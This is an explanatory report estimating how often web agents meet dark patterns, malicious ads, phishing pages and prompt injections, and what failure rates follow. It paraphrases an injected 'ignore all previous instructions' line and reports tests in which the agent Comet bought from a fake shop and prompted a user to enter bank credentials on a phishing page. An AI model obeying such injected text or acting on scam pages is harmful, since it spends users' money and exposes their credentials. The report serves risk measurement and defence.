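# How often AI agents meet manipulative and malicious content on the web, and what failure rates that allows

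## What has to be estimated, and in what units?

A web agent is an AI system that reads web pages and acts on them to carry out a task for a user. Some agents are built into a browser, such as Perplexity's Comet. Others are browser add-ons, such as Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, or control a browser from outside. People use them to compare prices, book travel, fill in forms and buy things. A fair amount of web content is designed to trick visitors, and an agent that loads enough pages will meet some of it. How reliable the agent has to be depends on how often it meets such content, how often it then goes wrong, and how much damage follows.

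Suppose a user asks an agent to buy running shoes for under $100. The agent searches the web, opens a result, reads the product page, adds the shoes to the basket, fills in the address and card number, and submits the order. *Skim* (Wong, Nath and colleagues, 2026) describes the loop that runs at each step. Software loads the current page, a language model receives some representation of it and picks the next action, and the software performs that action. The loop repeats until the agent judges the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. In the median task that Wong and colleagues examined, two-thirds of the steps only moved the agent between pages.

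The model receives text derived from the page's code, a screenshot, or both. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (Iqbal, 2026) explains that, with text, the software numbers each element and the model gives the number of the one to click. With a screenshot, the model gives screen coordinates. Most pages include pieces from outside companies, such as advertisements and embedded widgets; Iqbal cites a measurement that found third parties on 92% of pages. A browser tracks where content comes from and limits what one party's code can do to another's, but both the text and the screenshot lose this record of origin. In the text version, for example, an advertisement and the shop's own checkout button both reach the model as plain text.

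### Four hazards

A hazard is a page element that could lead an agent to act against its user's interest. The estimates cover four kinds.

A dark pattern, or deceptive pattern, is an interface design that steers, deceives or pressures a visitor into a choice that benefits the site. One shop in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), a study of about 11,000 shopping websites, used a pre-ticked box to add a $4.99 screen protector to the basket, so an agent that clicked straight through to the checkout would buy it.

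Malvertising is advertising that delivers malware or leads to a scam. For *Scamlexity*, a test of the AI agent Comet, the security company Guardio built a fake Walmart shop and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch there. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the purchase without asking. In others, it refused or left the checkout to the user. Guardio started Comet on the shop's page, but it lists misleading social media ads, a form of malvertising, among the ways people reach such shops.

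A phishing page impersonates a trusted service to collect credentials or payment details. Guardio also sent Comet an email made to look like it came from an investment manager at Wells Fargo. The email linked to a real phishing page that had been live for several days. Comet opened the link, treated the login form as the bank's, and prompted the user to enter their credentials.

Prompt injection (short for indirect prompt injection) is text in outside content, here a web page, written so that an AI system reading it treats it as an instruction. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) reports pages with a line that orders the AI to ignore all previous instructions and tell the user to visit a different website. Such text is often in parts of the page that a browser never displays, so a person viewing the page wouldn't see it.

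These categories overlap. The fake Walmart shop is a phishing page by the definition above, and the ad that leads to it is malvertising. An ad can also contain an injected instruction. Any total of harms has to count a stolen card number once, however many hazards contributed to it.

### From hazards to expected harms

Four quantities are easy to run together:

- Prevalence is the share of sites or pages in a sample that contain a hazard. It describes the sample, whether or not any agent ever goes there.
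- The exposure rate is the share of an agent's own page views, or of its tasks, in which it meets the hazard. It depends on where the agent goes.
- Susceptibility is the probability that the agent is misled, given that it has met the hazard.
- Severity is how bad the result is. An unwanted screen protector and a stolen bank login are both failures, and nobody would weigh them equally.

Exposure and susceptibility can move in opposite directions. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports the success rate only for prompt injections that reached the model, because an agent sometimes never encounters the malicious text during a task. Fewer attacks reached Claude Opus 4.5 than later models, but 17.6% of those that did succeeded, compared with 3.8% for the later Opus 5, both before any additional safeguards. Dividing successes by all tests would have combined the two effects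 and made the older model look less susceptible than it was.

The basic formula is:

expected harms = page views × exposure rate × susceptibility, summed over hazards

If an agent makes N page views, with exposure rate eᵢ and susceptibility sᵢ for hazard i, the expected number of harms is N × (e₁s₁ + e₂s₂ + …). Multiplying each term by a weight wᵢ, such as the average loss in dollars, accounts for severity. The table below applies this to one million page views, using all invented inputs.

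| Hazard | Exposure rate | Encounters | Susceptibility | Expected harms | Loss per harm | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-ticked extra | 1 in 50 | 20,000 | 30% | 6,000 | $5 | $30,000 |
| Phishing page | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 20% | 2 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

The pre-ticked box causes 3,000 times as many harms as the phishing page, but 7.5 times as much financial loss. Someone who thinks a stolen login costs far more than $2,000 could conclude that the phishing page does more damage, so it makes sense to keep the raw counts and apply the weights afterwards.

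The formula can mislead in two ways. First, susceptibility has to be an average over the hazards the agent really meets. Anthropic's figures come from strong attacks that professional red-teamers (people hired to test a system by attacking it) supplied, and an agent's failure rate against crude everyday scams could be quite different. Second, the same expected number of harms can be spread very differently over time. An average of two a month could mean two in most months, or none for years and then a hundred in a week. The formula still gives the correct average if failures are clustered, and they probably will be, because many users run the same model and a trick that works on one copy is likely to work on the others.

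### Two readings of "failure rate"

Suppose an agent meets a hazard on one page view in 1,000 and falls for one hazard in ten. Its failure rate is 10% conditional on meeting a hazard, and 0.01% averaged over all page views, most of which involve no hazard. People use "per-action failure rate" for either figure, though here they differ by a factor of 1,000.

From here on, "susceptibility" means the failure rate given exposure, and "per-action failure rate" means the average over all actions, which is the exposure rate multiplied by susceptibility.

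Confusing susceptibility with the per-action failure rate leads to errors in both directions. Someone who took Anthropic's 3.8% for an average over all actions would expect 38,000 successful attacks in a million page views. With an invented exposure rate of 1 in 100,000, the same susceptibility gives 0.38 expected successes. A tiny per-action failure rate also doesn't show that an agent is robust. If hazards turn up on one page view in 1,000, an agent that falls for every one has a per-action failure rate of only 0.1%.

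One action here means one page view and everything the agent does on that page. Agents often scroll, type and click several times on a page, so counting each click as an action would lower the rate of harm without any change in the agent's behavior. At five clicks per page, the rate per click is a fifth of the rate per page view.

### Per site, per page, per visit, per task

Measurement studies report hazards in different units, and the numbers are not interchangeable. For example, a web might consist of 100 shops with 100 pages each. Ten of the shops each have a hazard on only one page, the checkout. One of these ten receives 9,900 of the 19,800 total visits, and the other 99 shops receive 100 each. Each visit is one task in which the agent loads ten pages, and one task in five ends at the checkout.

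| Unit | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Per site | 10 of 100 shops | 10% |
| Per page | 10 of 10,000 pages | 0.1% |
| Per visit | 10,800 of 19,800 visits go to an affected shop | 54.5% |
| Per task | 2,160 of 19,800 tasks open an affected checkout page | 10.9% |
| Per page view | 2,160 of 198,000 page views | 1.1% |

All five rates describe the same web. The rates per site and per page are prevalence, but the formula above uses the rate per page view. If the popular shop removes the hazard from its checkout and one of the small shops adds it, prevalence stays at 10% of sites and 0.1% of pages. But only 1,000 visits now go to an affected shop, so the rate per page view drops from 1.1% to 0.1%. A study that gives every site or every page equal weight could not detect that change.

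Real web traffic is less concentrated than in the example of one shop with half of all visits, but the difference is smaller than it might seem. Ruth, Fass and colleagues (2022), in *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web*, found that a single website accounted for 17% of all page loads in Chrome on Windows computers. Six sites accounted for 25%, and the top 10,000 for around 70%. What happens on a handful of sites can therefore matter more than what happens on the next million.

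The number of affected sites can also be much smaller than the number of affected pages. In their main sample, Khodayari and colleagues found prompt injections on 9,676 pages across only 285 hosts (a host is a named web server, such as shop.example.com), an average of about 34 pages per host. They argue that the number of hosts is the more meaningful count when a site's operator adds an instruction to every page with one setting. The page count is more informative when many strangers each put an instruction in their own job posting on a shared platform.

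### Crawls, popularity lists and telemetry

Most of the available numbers come from crawls. A crawl is one run of a crawler, a program that starts from a list of web addresses, automatically fetches and stores each page, and may also follow the links it finds. The simplest crawlers only download the page's code. More elaborate ones use a real browser, so the page's scripts run and its ads load. Both kinds tend to miss pages that appear only after a login or with an item in the shopping basket, unless someone programs them to log in or add an item.

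Common Crawl is a nonprofit that publishes a free crawl of the web about once a month. The October 2025 crawl holds 2.61 billion pages from 47 million hosts (Common Crawl, *October 2025 Crawl Archive Now Available*, 2025), and Khodayari and colleagues searched roughly half of it. The crawler follows robots.txt, a file in which site owners state which pages automated visitors may fetch, and gives priority to pages close to the core of the web's network of links. Neither rule depends on how many people open a page, so a share of Common Crawl's pages is a prevalence figure.

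Other studies begin with a popularity list, which ranks websites by estimated traffic. *Tranco* (Le Pochat, Van Goethem et al., 2018) compared four such lists, whose sources included a panel of browser users, lookups of site addresses, and links from other sites. Together the lists contained about 2.82 million sites, but only around 70,000 appeared in all four. Each list also included some sites that Google flagged as dangerous, so a high rank doesn't guarantee that a site is safe. The paper introduced a combined list, also called Tranco, that changes much less from day to day and is harder to manipulate. It now draws on five sources, including Google's data on Chrome users. The list doesn't show how much more estimated traffic one site has than another, though, and a study that counts its top 10,000 sites equally still yields a rate per site.

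Telemetry, the other main kind of evidence, consists of records that software sends back about what real users did or encountered. The page-load shares above come from telemetry collected from several hundred million Chrome users who had agreed to share their browsing history. Unlike a crawl, telemetry captures actual visits, but it leaves out private browsing and anyone who did not opt in.

A crawler and a person can also meet different content on the same site. Zeber, Bird and colleagues (2020), in *The Representativeness of Automated Web Crawls as a Surrogate for Human Browsing*, ran a crawl of popular sites and compared it with records of 30 million site visits by about 52,000 Firefox users over the same period. On those popular sites, the crawler contacted a median of 11.6 outside domains per visit, compared with 4.5 for the users' browsers. For known tracking companies, the medians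 were 6.1 and 1.9. A crawl could therefore overstate how much third-party content, including advertising, a person would meet. It's less clear whether an agent resembles the crawler or the person. An agent that runs in a fresh automated browser on a cloud server probably looks to a website much like that crawler. One that works inside its user's own browser, with the user's cookies and logins, probably looks more like the user.

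## How common are dark patterns on shopping, subscription and consent pages?

Published figures for the share of sites with at least one dark pattern range from 11% to 97%. The studies examined different kinds of sites, to different depths, and counted different designs as dark patterns. Some of what they counted, such as long privacy policies, could hardly harm an agent. The estimates require a narrower measure, the rate at which an agent would meet designs that could make it spend its user's money, give away its user's data, or waste steps.

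### Shopping sites

For *Dark Patterns at Scale*, a Princeton-led team identified 19,455 English-language shops from a list of 361,102 popular websites and obtained product pages from 11,286 of the shops. A crawler collected up to five product pages per shop, 53,180 in all. On each page, a second program chose options such as size and color, added the item to the basket, and tried to continue to the checkout. In a test on 100 product pages, it reached the checkout on 66.

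The crawler split every page into small blocks of visible text, about 13 million in total. The team replaced all numbers with a placeholder, so that "3 left" and "5 left" became identical, and removed duplicates. Software then grouped the remaining 1.3 million blocks into 10,277 clusters with similar wording, so that researchers could skim the text quickly and decide for themselves what was a dark pattern. One researcher kept the 1,768 clusters that might contain dark patterns. Two researchers labeled a sample of 200 of these, using screenshots and visits to the live sites, and one of them labeled the rest. Their agreement on the sample had a Cohen's kappa of 0.74, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

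"Dark Patterns at Scale" found 1,818 instances of dark patterns on 1,254 shopping sites, or 11.1% of the sites it examined. Popular sites were more likely to have them, so a rate weighted by visits would probably be higher. The researchers call their result a lower bound because they searched only the text of product, basket and checkout pages.

About 82% of the instances were messages about urgency, scarcity or other customers' behavior. Low-stock messages appeared in 581 shops, countdown timers in 361, and notices about other shoppers' activity in 264. Designs that change what the customer pays were much rarer. Seven shops added items the customer hadn't chosen to the basket, five revealed a fee at the last step, and 13 presented a recurring charge as a one-time fee or a free trial.

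Some of the pressure messages are true, since a shop may really have only three pairs of shoes left. To find false ones, the researchers had their crawler revisit the sites every four hours for five days. They counted a timer as deceptive if it reset with the same offer still available, or if the offer stayed valid after it ran out, and 157 of the 393 timers were deceptive. They also read the code behind notices about other shoppers and found 29 false ones, most of which used randomly generated content. In all, 183 shops (1.6%) had at least one outright deceptive pattern. An agent that opens a page only once can't check whether a timer resets or the offer outlasts it, so it usually can't tell a false timer from a real one.

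The team also identified 22 outside companies that supply shops with ready-made dark patterns. The same design can therefore appear on many unrelated sites, and an agent that mishandles it on one will probably mishandle it on the others.

European regulators found a higher rate in a smaller sample. Several authorities jointly checked 399 online shops for only three categories of dark pattern and found at least one on 148 of them, or 37%, according to Osborne Clarke's *European consumer protection watchdogs publish 'dark patterns' statistics* (2023). EUbusiness reports that 23 of the sites hid information to get customers into a subscription, and that 27 of 102 apps from the same shops had at least one of the three categories.

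In a later sweep, authorities checked the Black Friday and Cyber Monday discounts of 314 online traders (SCL's *European Commission and consumer authority investigate Black Friday discounts* (2026)). Thirty percent of them displayed discounts incorrectly, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Consumer Protection Cooperation Network found 30% of online traders incorrectly referencing discounts* (2026). Not every incorrect discount is deliberate, but an accidental one affects an agent in the same way. If an agent is told to buy once the price drops by a quarter, an inflated "before" price could trigger the purchase.

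All of these counts relied on people to judge what was deceptive. Nayak, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used a language model instead in *Automatically Detecting Online Deceptive Patterns*. Their system, AutoBot, takes a screenshot of one page and extracts each piece of text with its position, size and colors. The model then classifies whether each element is deceptive, and in what way. They ran it on 6,626 popular sites from the Tranco list and 4,492 shops built on the e-commerce platform Shopify. Sneaking was the most common category in both groups. Interface interference, which includes false scarcity and urgency, was second on the Shopify shops. Forced action, such as a cookie notice with no clear way to refuse, was second on the popular sites.

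That ranking looks inconsistent with *Dark Patterns at Scale*, which found sneaking on only 23 shops (0.2%), but most of the difference probably comes from how the two studies define sneaking. The 2019 study counts unrequested items, fees disclosed late and undisclosed recurring charges. Nayak and colleagues also count disguised ads, confusing wording, and small print that turns an email sign-up into consent to marketing. On the 1,152 sites they labeled by hand to test AutoBot, only 28 of the 903 sneaking elements were hidden costs. A high rate of sneaking under their definition therefore doesn't mean that charges are added at many shops.

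Against those hand labels, 90% of the elements that AutoBot flagged as deceptive really were, and it caught 97% of the deceptive ones. About half of the test sites came from the 2019 collection of sites with dark patterns, however, so false alarms would probably make up a larger share of what it flags on ordinary sites. (How to correct for detector error comes later.)

### Subscriptions and accounts

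Two international networks of regulators ran sweeps in the same week, from January 29 to February 2, 2024. Consumer authorities in the International Consumer Protection and Enforcement Network (ICPEN) examined 642 websites and apps that sold subscriptions. The US Federal Trade Commission reported that nearly 76% had at least one possible dark pattern and nearly 67% had more than one (FTC (2024)). The most common were hiding or delaying information that might affect a purchase, and using the layout to steer customers, for example with preselected options. The results don't show how many of these possible dark patterns broke the law.

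The Global Privacy Enforcement Network's *GPEN Sweep 2024* (2024) describes the other sweep, in which officials from 26 privacy authorities checked 899 websites and 111 apps, though some sites may be counted twice. The officials tried to choose privacy settings, find privacy information, log out and delete an account. They found at least one dark pattern on 97% of the sites and apps.

By far the most common dark pattern was a privacy policy that was longer than 3,000 words or hard to understand, as 89% of them were. That may well discourage a person from reading, but a language model can read 3,000 words in seconds. Difficulty deleting an account is more relevant to an agent. The officials couldn't find the option to do so 55% of the time.

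GPEN also gives rates per interaction, each interaction being one specified action, such as answering a cookie prompt or finding the privacy policy. Officials met interface interference in 43% of interactions and obstruction in 39%. Rates per interaction correspond more closely to an agent's actions than rates per site do. But the officials went looking for privacy settings and deletion pages, which a shopping agent would rarely open.

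The European Commission's *Behavioural study on unfair commercial practices in the digital environment* (2023) also found dark patterns on 97% of the websites and apps most popular with EU consumers. It used mystery shopping, in which researchers pose as ordinary customers. Hidden information and visually favored options were the most common patterns, followed by preselected options, repeated prompts, difficult cancellation and forced registration. Countdown timers and limited-time messages were common on shopping platforms, while repeated prompts were more typical of health and fitness services.

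### Consent banners

An agent can avoid account deletion pages, but it can encounter consent banners during any task because they appear on many kinds of sites. These banners ask permission to store cookies, small files that sites use to remember visitors and often to track them across the web.

Singh, Jin and Kim (2026), in *When the Abyss Looks Back*, built UMBRA, a tool that loads a site, finds the consent banner, reads its text, clicks the options, and records the cookies at each stage. They ran it on 14,000 sites between January and October 2025: 10,000 top-ranked sites worldwide, 2,000 EU sites, and 2,000 sites with .us addresses. About 12,100 loaded, and UMBRA found a banner on 1,960 of them. The percentages below are shares of those 1,960 banners, calculated from the counts in the paper.

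| Pattern | EU (838 banners) | US (84) | Global (1,038) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing takes more clicks than accepting, or is impossible | 62% | 63% | 59% |
| Site sets cookies before the visitor chooses | 45% | 83% | 69% |
| Site still sets cookies after the visitor refuses | 23% | 25% | 24% |
| No visible way to withdraw consent later | 43% | 55% | 41% |
| Withdrawing consent is possible but hard | 33% | 38% | 42% |
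| Refusing costs money | 9% | 4% | 4% |
| Banner covers more than 60% of the window | 50% | 40% | 36% |
| Banner text is hard to read | 80% | 33% | 63% |
| Banner doesn't give the purpose of the cookies | 51% | 63% | 39% |
| Banner doesn't explain what cookies are | over 99% | 98% | over 99% |

The paper prints 57% instead of 33% for hard withdrawal in the EU. The 57% is consistent with counting the 275 affected banners out of only the 480 that offered any way to withdraw. The US column covers only 84 banners, so a few sites could change its percentages by several points.

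UMBRA also reported no cases of five older patterns, including visually highlighted "accept" buttons and banners whose only option is to accept. These zeros are hard to believe, because Singh and colleagues themselves associate highlighted "accept" buttons with two large suppliers of banner software, and another recent crawl found many similar designs.

*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Cookie Notice Privacy and Accessibility* (Clarke and Mehrnezhad, 2026) describes a crawl of websites from the UK in May 2026. Of the 2,061 sites that loaded, 1,058 (51%) showed a cookie notice. Of those notices, 33% had no direct way to refuse, and another 17% had a less prominent one. At these rates, a crawler connecting from the UK would meet a notice without a direct refusal option on about one site in six (51% × 33% ≈ 17%).

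UMBRA found banners on far fewer sites, 12% of the global ones that loaded. The crawler's location could explain some of the gap, because many sites show banners only to visitors from places whose laws require them. UMBRA may also have missed banners. The share of sites with banners affects an agent's exposure rate more than the exact share of banners with each pattern. In UMBRA's count, about 7% of the global sites that loaded made refusing harder than accepting. If half of all sites had banners and the same share of those banners made refusing harder, the figure would be about 30%.

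If a site sets cookies before anyone has clicked, or keeps setting them after a refusal, even a perfect agent can't protect its user with the consent banner. Clarke and Mehrnezhad cite an earlier study of 97,000 EU sites, in which 65.4% of the sites with a "reject" option still set analytics or advertising cookies after a refusal. These harms shouldn't count toward the agent's failure rate, because no improvement in the agent would reduce them.

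### Why 11% and 97% can both be right

| Source | Sample | Method | At least one pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Dark Patterns at Scale* | 11,286 English-language shops | Crawl toward checkout, text only | 11% |
| Osborne Clarke on the EU sweep | 399 online shops | Officials, three categories | 37% |
| FTC on the ICPEN sweep | 642 subscription sites and apps | Officials, several types of pattern | 76% |
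| Global Privacy Enforcement Network | 1,010 sites and apps | Officials, privacy tasks | 97% |
| European Commission | Most popular sites and apps in the EU | Mystery shoppers | 97% |

Part of the spread comes from how many things each study checks, because more checks make a site more likely to fail at least one. If each check independently had a 30% chance of finding a dark pattern, the same sites would show a rate of 30% with one check, 66% with three and 97% with ten. The 15 types in the 2019 crawl each appeared on only about 1% of shops on average, so checking for all of them found dark patterns on just 11% of shops.

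The definition of a dark pattern also affects the count. The GPEN sweep would count a 3,001-word privacy policy, but the crawl of shops wouldn't. A study that counted every cookie banner without an explanation of cookies would find a dark pattern on nearly all of them. Both definitions are reasonable for a regulator who cares about informed consent, but the resulting totals are weak evidence of whether an agent would buy the wrong thing.

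The samples differ too. The 2019 crawl included thousands of less popular shops, while the European Commission chose the most popular sites and apps. The crawl found more dark patterns on the more popular shops. ICPEN picked sellers of subscriptions, which have an obvious reason to make signing up easier than leaving. In the GPEN sweep, each authority chose its own sector. None of them used a random sample of the pages that people or agents visit.

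How far a study goes into a site also affects which dark patterns it can find. AutoBot analyzes a single screenshot, so by design it leaves out patterns that span several pages, including items added to a basket without the shopper's consent. The 2019 crawler went further, but failed to reach the checkout in about a third of its test runs. Officials in the sweeps could sign up and check whether there was a way to cancel.

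The crawl of shops also grouped text and ignored color and layout. It found visual tricks on only 24 shops, mostly when an element's text happened to attract attention. GPEN officials, who viewed the sites and apps on screen, reported that 57% made the less private option easier to select when they offered a choice.

The crawl data are also old, since the team compiled its list of shops in August 2018. Some of the difference from the 2023 and 2024 sweeps could be growth in dark patterns since then. None of the available studies repeated the 2019 procedure on a new list of shops, so they can't show how much of the difference is due to growth rather than method.

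### What turns up when an agent follows the whole process

A web agent can measure dark patterns by going through a process from start to finish on hundreds of sites. Sun, Vekaria and Nithyanand (2026), in *On the Suitability of LLM-Driven Agents for Dark Pattern Audits*, tried this on data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information. California law gives people the right to request a copy of the data a broker holds on them. The researchers examined how 456 websites from the state's register of data brokers handle these requests.

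A person first worked through the process on 100 randomly chosen sites, stopping before the final submission. Annotators labeled the recordings for eight kinds of dark pattern. Then an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 followed the same steps on those 100 sites, and later on the other 356.

Several of the patterns can be seen only by looking at more than one page. On 27% of the hand-labeled sites, the instructions were split across several pages. On 26%, two sources contradicted each other, for example when one page accepted requests by email and another allowed only a web form. On 38%, a link or button led somewhere other than its label suggested. A crawler could store all of these pages and still miss these problems, because each page may look fine by itself. The most common pattern, on 56% of the sites, was an unnecessary barrier, such as a demand for a government ID.

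The agent agreed with the human labels in 71% of cases when its instructions contained only definitions of the patterns. With worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, agreement rose to 87%. In this second setup, 88% of the patterns the agent reported were in the human labels, and it found 74% of the patterns that humans had labeled. Its accuracy may be lower on unfamiliar sites, because the researchers drew many of the examples from the same 100 sites.

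The agent did best with patterns visible on one screen. It caught every case where a distracting element competed with the one the user needed, and 91% of cases with unnecessary extra steps. It caught only 41% of cases of hidden information, which was often in sections that a visitor has to expand. The two human annotators also had trouble. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was just 0.52 on the first 20 sites and rose to 0.74 on the next 20, after they had discussed their disagreements. Some of the agent's apparent errors may therefore be cases on which reasonable people would differ.

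The agent also failed to finish on some sites. Its software reported success on 95% of the first 100 sites and 89% of the rest, but a stricter check lowered these rates to 87% and 79%. Security measures such as CAPTCHAs caused 26% of the failures, and crashes, timeouts and other technical problems caused 27%. In another 10%, the agent never found the request process. Sun and colleagues excluded all unfinished sites from their prevalence figures, although they note that an unfindable process could itself be a dark pattern. The results may therefore leave out the sites that obstruct visitors most effectively.

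On the 356 sites without human labels, the agent reported barriers on 49% of those where it finished, misleading links or buttons on 25%, and scattered instructions on 20%. Six of the eight patterns were less common than in the hand-labeled sample, as expected if the agent misses about a quarter of cases, though the two groups of sites could also differ. Data brokers have little incentive to make these requests easy, so these rates shouldn't be applied to shops. However, studies of single pages will undercount patterns in any process with many steps, including checkouts and cancellations. An agent that can label a dark pattern when asked to look for one may still fall for it during an ordinary task.

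### Money, data or wasted steps

The table below sorts the main patterns by the worst harm each could plausibly cause an agent's user. The sorting is a matter of judgment. The rates can't be added up because they have different denominators.

| Possible harm | Pattern | How common |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Shop adds an item to the basket | 0.06% of 11,286 shops |
| Money | Fee appears only at the last step | 0.04% of 11,286 shops |
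| Money | Undisclosed recurring charge | 0.1% of 11,286 shops |
| Money | Shop hides information to sell a subscription | 5.8% of 399 shops |
| Money | Preselected expensive version, or pressure to buy one or an add-on | 0.5% of 11,286 shops |
| Money | Incorrect discount | 30% of 314 traders |
| Money, if it rushes the agent | Countdown timer | 3.2% of 11,286 shops |
| Money, if it rushes the agent | Low-stock message | 5.1% of 11,286 shops |
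| Data | No direct way to refuse cookies | 33% of 1,058 notices |
| Data | Less private option preselected | 48% of sites and apps that offered a privacy choice |
| Data | Wording that shames visitors who decline, often in requests for an email address | 1.5% of 11,286 shops |
| Steps, or data if the agent gives up | Refusing cookies takes more clicks than accepting, or is impossible | 59% of 1,038 global banners |
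| Steps | No visible way to delete an account | 55% in the GPEN sweep |
| Little or none | Long or complicated privacy policy | 89% of policies in the GPEN sweep |

The same design can lead to different harms depending on what the agent does. If refusing cookies takes four clicks, an agent that refuses wastes a few steps, while one that accepts to save time gives away data. Clarke and Mehrnezhad measured a fivefold average increase in tracker activity after acceptance. How much data the trackers collect about the user depends on the agent's setup. In a fresh browser on a cloud server, they mostly collect data about a browser that will soon be discarded, but in the user's own browser they can add the visit to the data they already hold about that person.

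The effect of pressure messages on agents is the hardest to judge. A countdown timer may rush a person into buying. An agent has no obvious fear of missing out, but it does read the text, and could treat "offer ends in 10 minutes" as a reason to stop comparing prices. If agents turn out to ignore such messages, most of the 11% from the 2019 crawl would be irrelevant to them.

There is little evidence on how common the patterns that directly take money are, and the estimates vary widely. The 2019 crawl found undisclosed recurring charges on 13 of 11,286 shops, while the regulators found 23 of 399 hiding information to sell subscriptions. The two definitions are close enough to compare, though not identical, and the rates differ by a factor of 50. The crawl probably missed many cases, since it searched only text and often stopped before the checkout, and the regulators may have picked shops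 they already suspected. An agent that bought something from 1,000 different shops might therefore meet anywhere from one such shop to nearly 60.

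## How often do web advertisements lead to scams or malware?

Most sites don't choose the individual ads on their pages, so an agent can meet a scam even on an honest site. The most useful recent figures suggest that between one in 20,000 and one in 70 of the ads shown on ordinary websites is malicious, depending largely on which company supplied the ad. An agent's risk also depends on whether it sees ads at all and whether it clicks them.

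### How an ad reaches a page

A site that sells advertising space, known as a publisher, puts code called an ad tag on its page. When someone opens the page, the tag makes the browser request an ad from an ad network, which matches advertisers with publishers. The network either sends an ad or passes the request to another network, which can do the same (Li, Zhang and colleagues, *Knowing Your Enemy*, 2012).

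Networks often buy space at auction as if they were advertisers, then auction it again as if they were the publisher. *The Dark Alleys of Madison Avenue* (Zarras, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2014) found up to 15 successive auctions for a harmless ad and up to 30 for a malicious one. The browser follows this series of handovers, called the redirect chain, until one of the companies delivers an ad. If the visitor clicks the ad, the browser goes on to the landing page, which is the page the advertiser wants the visitor to reach.

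A scammer can act as an advertiser and buy space for an ad that looks harmless, or set up an ad network and buy space from reputable networks. In the second case, the malicious content goes straight to the visitor's browser, and the reputable networks have no chance to inspect it.

Li and colleagues traced a case of the second kind on the home page of freeonlinegames.com in 2011. The page's ad tag contacted Google and its ad exchange DoubleClick, which referred the browser to adsloader.com, a malicious network whose name resembled a legitimate company's. The network displayed an ordinary-looking image and loaded an invisible frame that sent the browser to a fake virus scanner, which prompted the visitor to download malware. The campaign reached 65 publishers' pages in about two months.

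Ads can still redirect visitors to scam pages without a click. Securonix's *Anatomy of a Malvertising Kill Chain* describes an ad on a Formula 1 news site that immediately sent a phone's browser to a page with false virus alerts, an alarm sound and a countdown timer. The scammers earned a commission if the visitor bought a real McAfee subscription through their link. An agent could land on a page like this even if it never clicks an ad.

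Search ads are text links that often appear above the ordinary results. Advertisers bid on search terms, and the search engine chooses among them by price, relevance and other factors. Dekker (2025) explains in *Exploring Malvertising Driven by Brand Impersonation in Search Engine Ads* that Google requires the address displayed in an ad to have the same domain as the landing page. An agent that checked only the domain could still trust a scam. Dekker found an ad that opened a search page on Facebook's real website, with a scammer's phone number inserted into the search text.

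### What the older crawls found

Li and colleagues had a crawler visit the home pages of the 90,000 most popular websites every three days from late June to the end of October 2011. It loaded each page three times per visit to get different ads, and did not click on any. They found ads or related tracking on 53,100 of the pages.

The researchers first checked every address in the redirect chains with two security scanners, Google Safe Browsing and Microsoft Forefront. At least one scanner flagged something on 286 pages. They then trained their own detector, MadTracer, on features of the chains, such as how common each domain was and how long its registration lasted. MadTracer flagged 617 pages, or 1.2% of those with ads, but the researchers couldn't confirm roughly a tenth of these.

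This isn't a rate per page view. The crawler loaded each page about 130 times, and one malicious chain was enough to count the page. Many of the cases also posed little danger to the visitor. On 244 of the flagged pages the problem was click fraud, in which hidden code generates fake clicks to cheat advertisers. Scams turned up on only 68. Most of the others had drive-by downloads, which install malware through a flaw in the browser or one of its plugins. (Some pages had more than one type.)

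Zarras and colleagues counted ads instead of pages. Over three months they collected 673,596 distinct ads from popular sites, obscure sites, and pages that an antivirus company had previously seen behaving maliciously. Their test for a malicious ad combined three methods:

- They checked whether more than five of 49 blacklists contained a domain that served the ad.
- An emulated browser ran the ad's code and looked for suspicious behavior, such as redirects typical of cloaking (showing different visitors different content).
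- Antivirus programs scanned any software that the ad tried to make the visitor download.

They found 6,601 malicious ads, or 1.0%, nearly three-quarters of them through the blacklists. Including known bad pages could have inflated the result, but probably not by much. The 10,000 most popular sites supplied 76.6% of all the ads and 82.3% of the malicious ones, so 1.05% of the ads on those sites were malicious. On the 10,000 least popular sites in the ranking, the share was about 0.5%. An agent that visited only well-known sites would still have encountered malicious ads.

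A few ad networks delivered malicious ads more than a third of the time, while the larger networks mostly had low rates. Later research concentrated on the worse networks. *TRIDENT* (Yang, Allen and colleagues, 2023) describes how attackers use low-tier ad networks to lure people to pages that trick them into doing things that harm them, such as installing fake software.

Web push notifications, which a website can send through the browser once a visitor has allowed them, have the highest share of malicious ads. In *When Push Comes to Ads*, Subramani, Yuan and colleagues (2020) collected 5,143 ads delivered this way and judged 51% malicious. An agent might never read these notifications, but if it clicks "Allow" to clear a prompt in its user's browser, the user could keep receiving the ads long after the task is over.

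The crawls from 2011 and 2014 don't reliably show how common drive-by downloads are today, because browsers have since dropped Flash and other plugins that attackers relied on. Scams don't need a software flaw, so the scam figures are probably less outdated.

### Ads blocked, ads shown and ads clicked

The largest numbers come from the platforms, and some of these numbers don't measure exposure. Google's *2025 Ads Safety Report* counts 8.3 billion ads blocked or removed in 2025, including 602 million for violations closely associated with scams. Google stopped over 99% of the 8.3 billion before anyone saw them, so up to 83 million ran.

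These figures can't give an exposure rate because they don't include how often those ads appeared, how many bad ads Google missed, or how many ads it showed in total. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Removed 8.3 Billion Ads* (2026) reports that the number of blocked ads rose by almost 63% from 5.1 billion the year before. That could mean more scams, better detection, or both.

An internal Meta document from December 2024 estimated that the company's platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads a day, meaning ads with clear signs of fraud. Reuters published the figure in November 2025, in an article that the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* reproduces. Meta claims 3.5 billion users, according to Manual do Usuário's *Facebook and Instagram are paradises for scammers, reveal Meta’s internal documents*, so this is about four such ads per person per day.

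The documents also allow a rough estimate of the share of ads that are scams. Meta projected that ads for scams and banned goods would bring in $16 billion, or 10.1% of its 2024 revenue, which implies total revenue of about $158 billion. The higher-risk scam ads brought in about $7 billion a year, or 4.4% of that total. If they cost the same per showing as other ads, they made up about 4.4% of the ads shown. That assumption is doubtful, because Meta banned advertisers only when its systems were at least 95% certain of fraud, and charged other suspected advertisers more.

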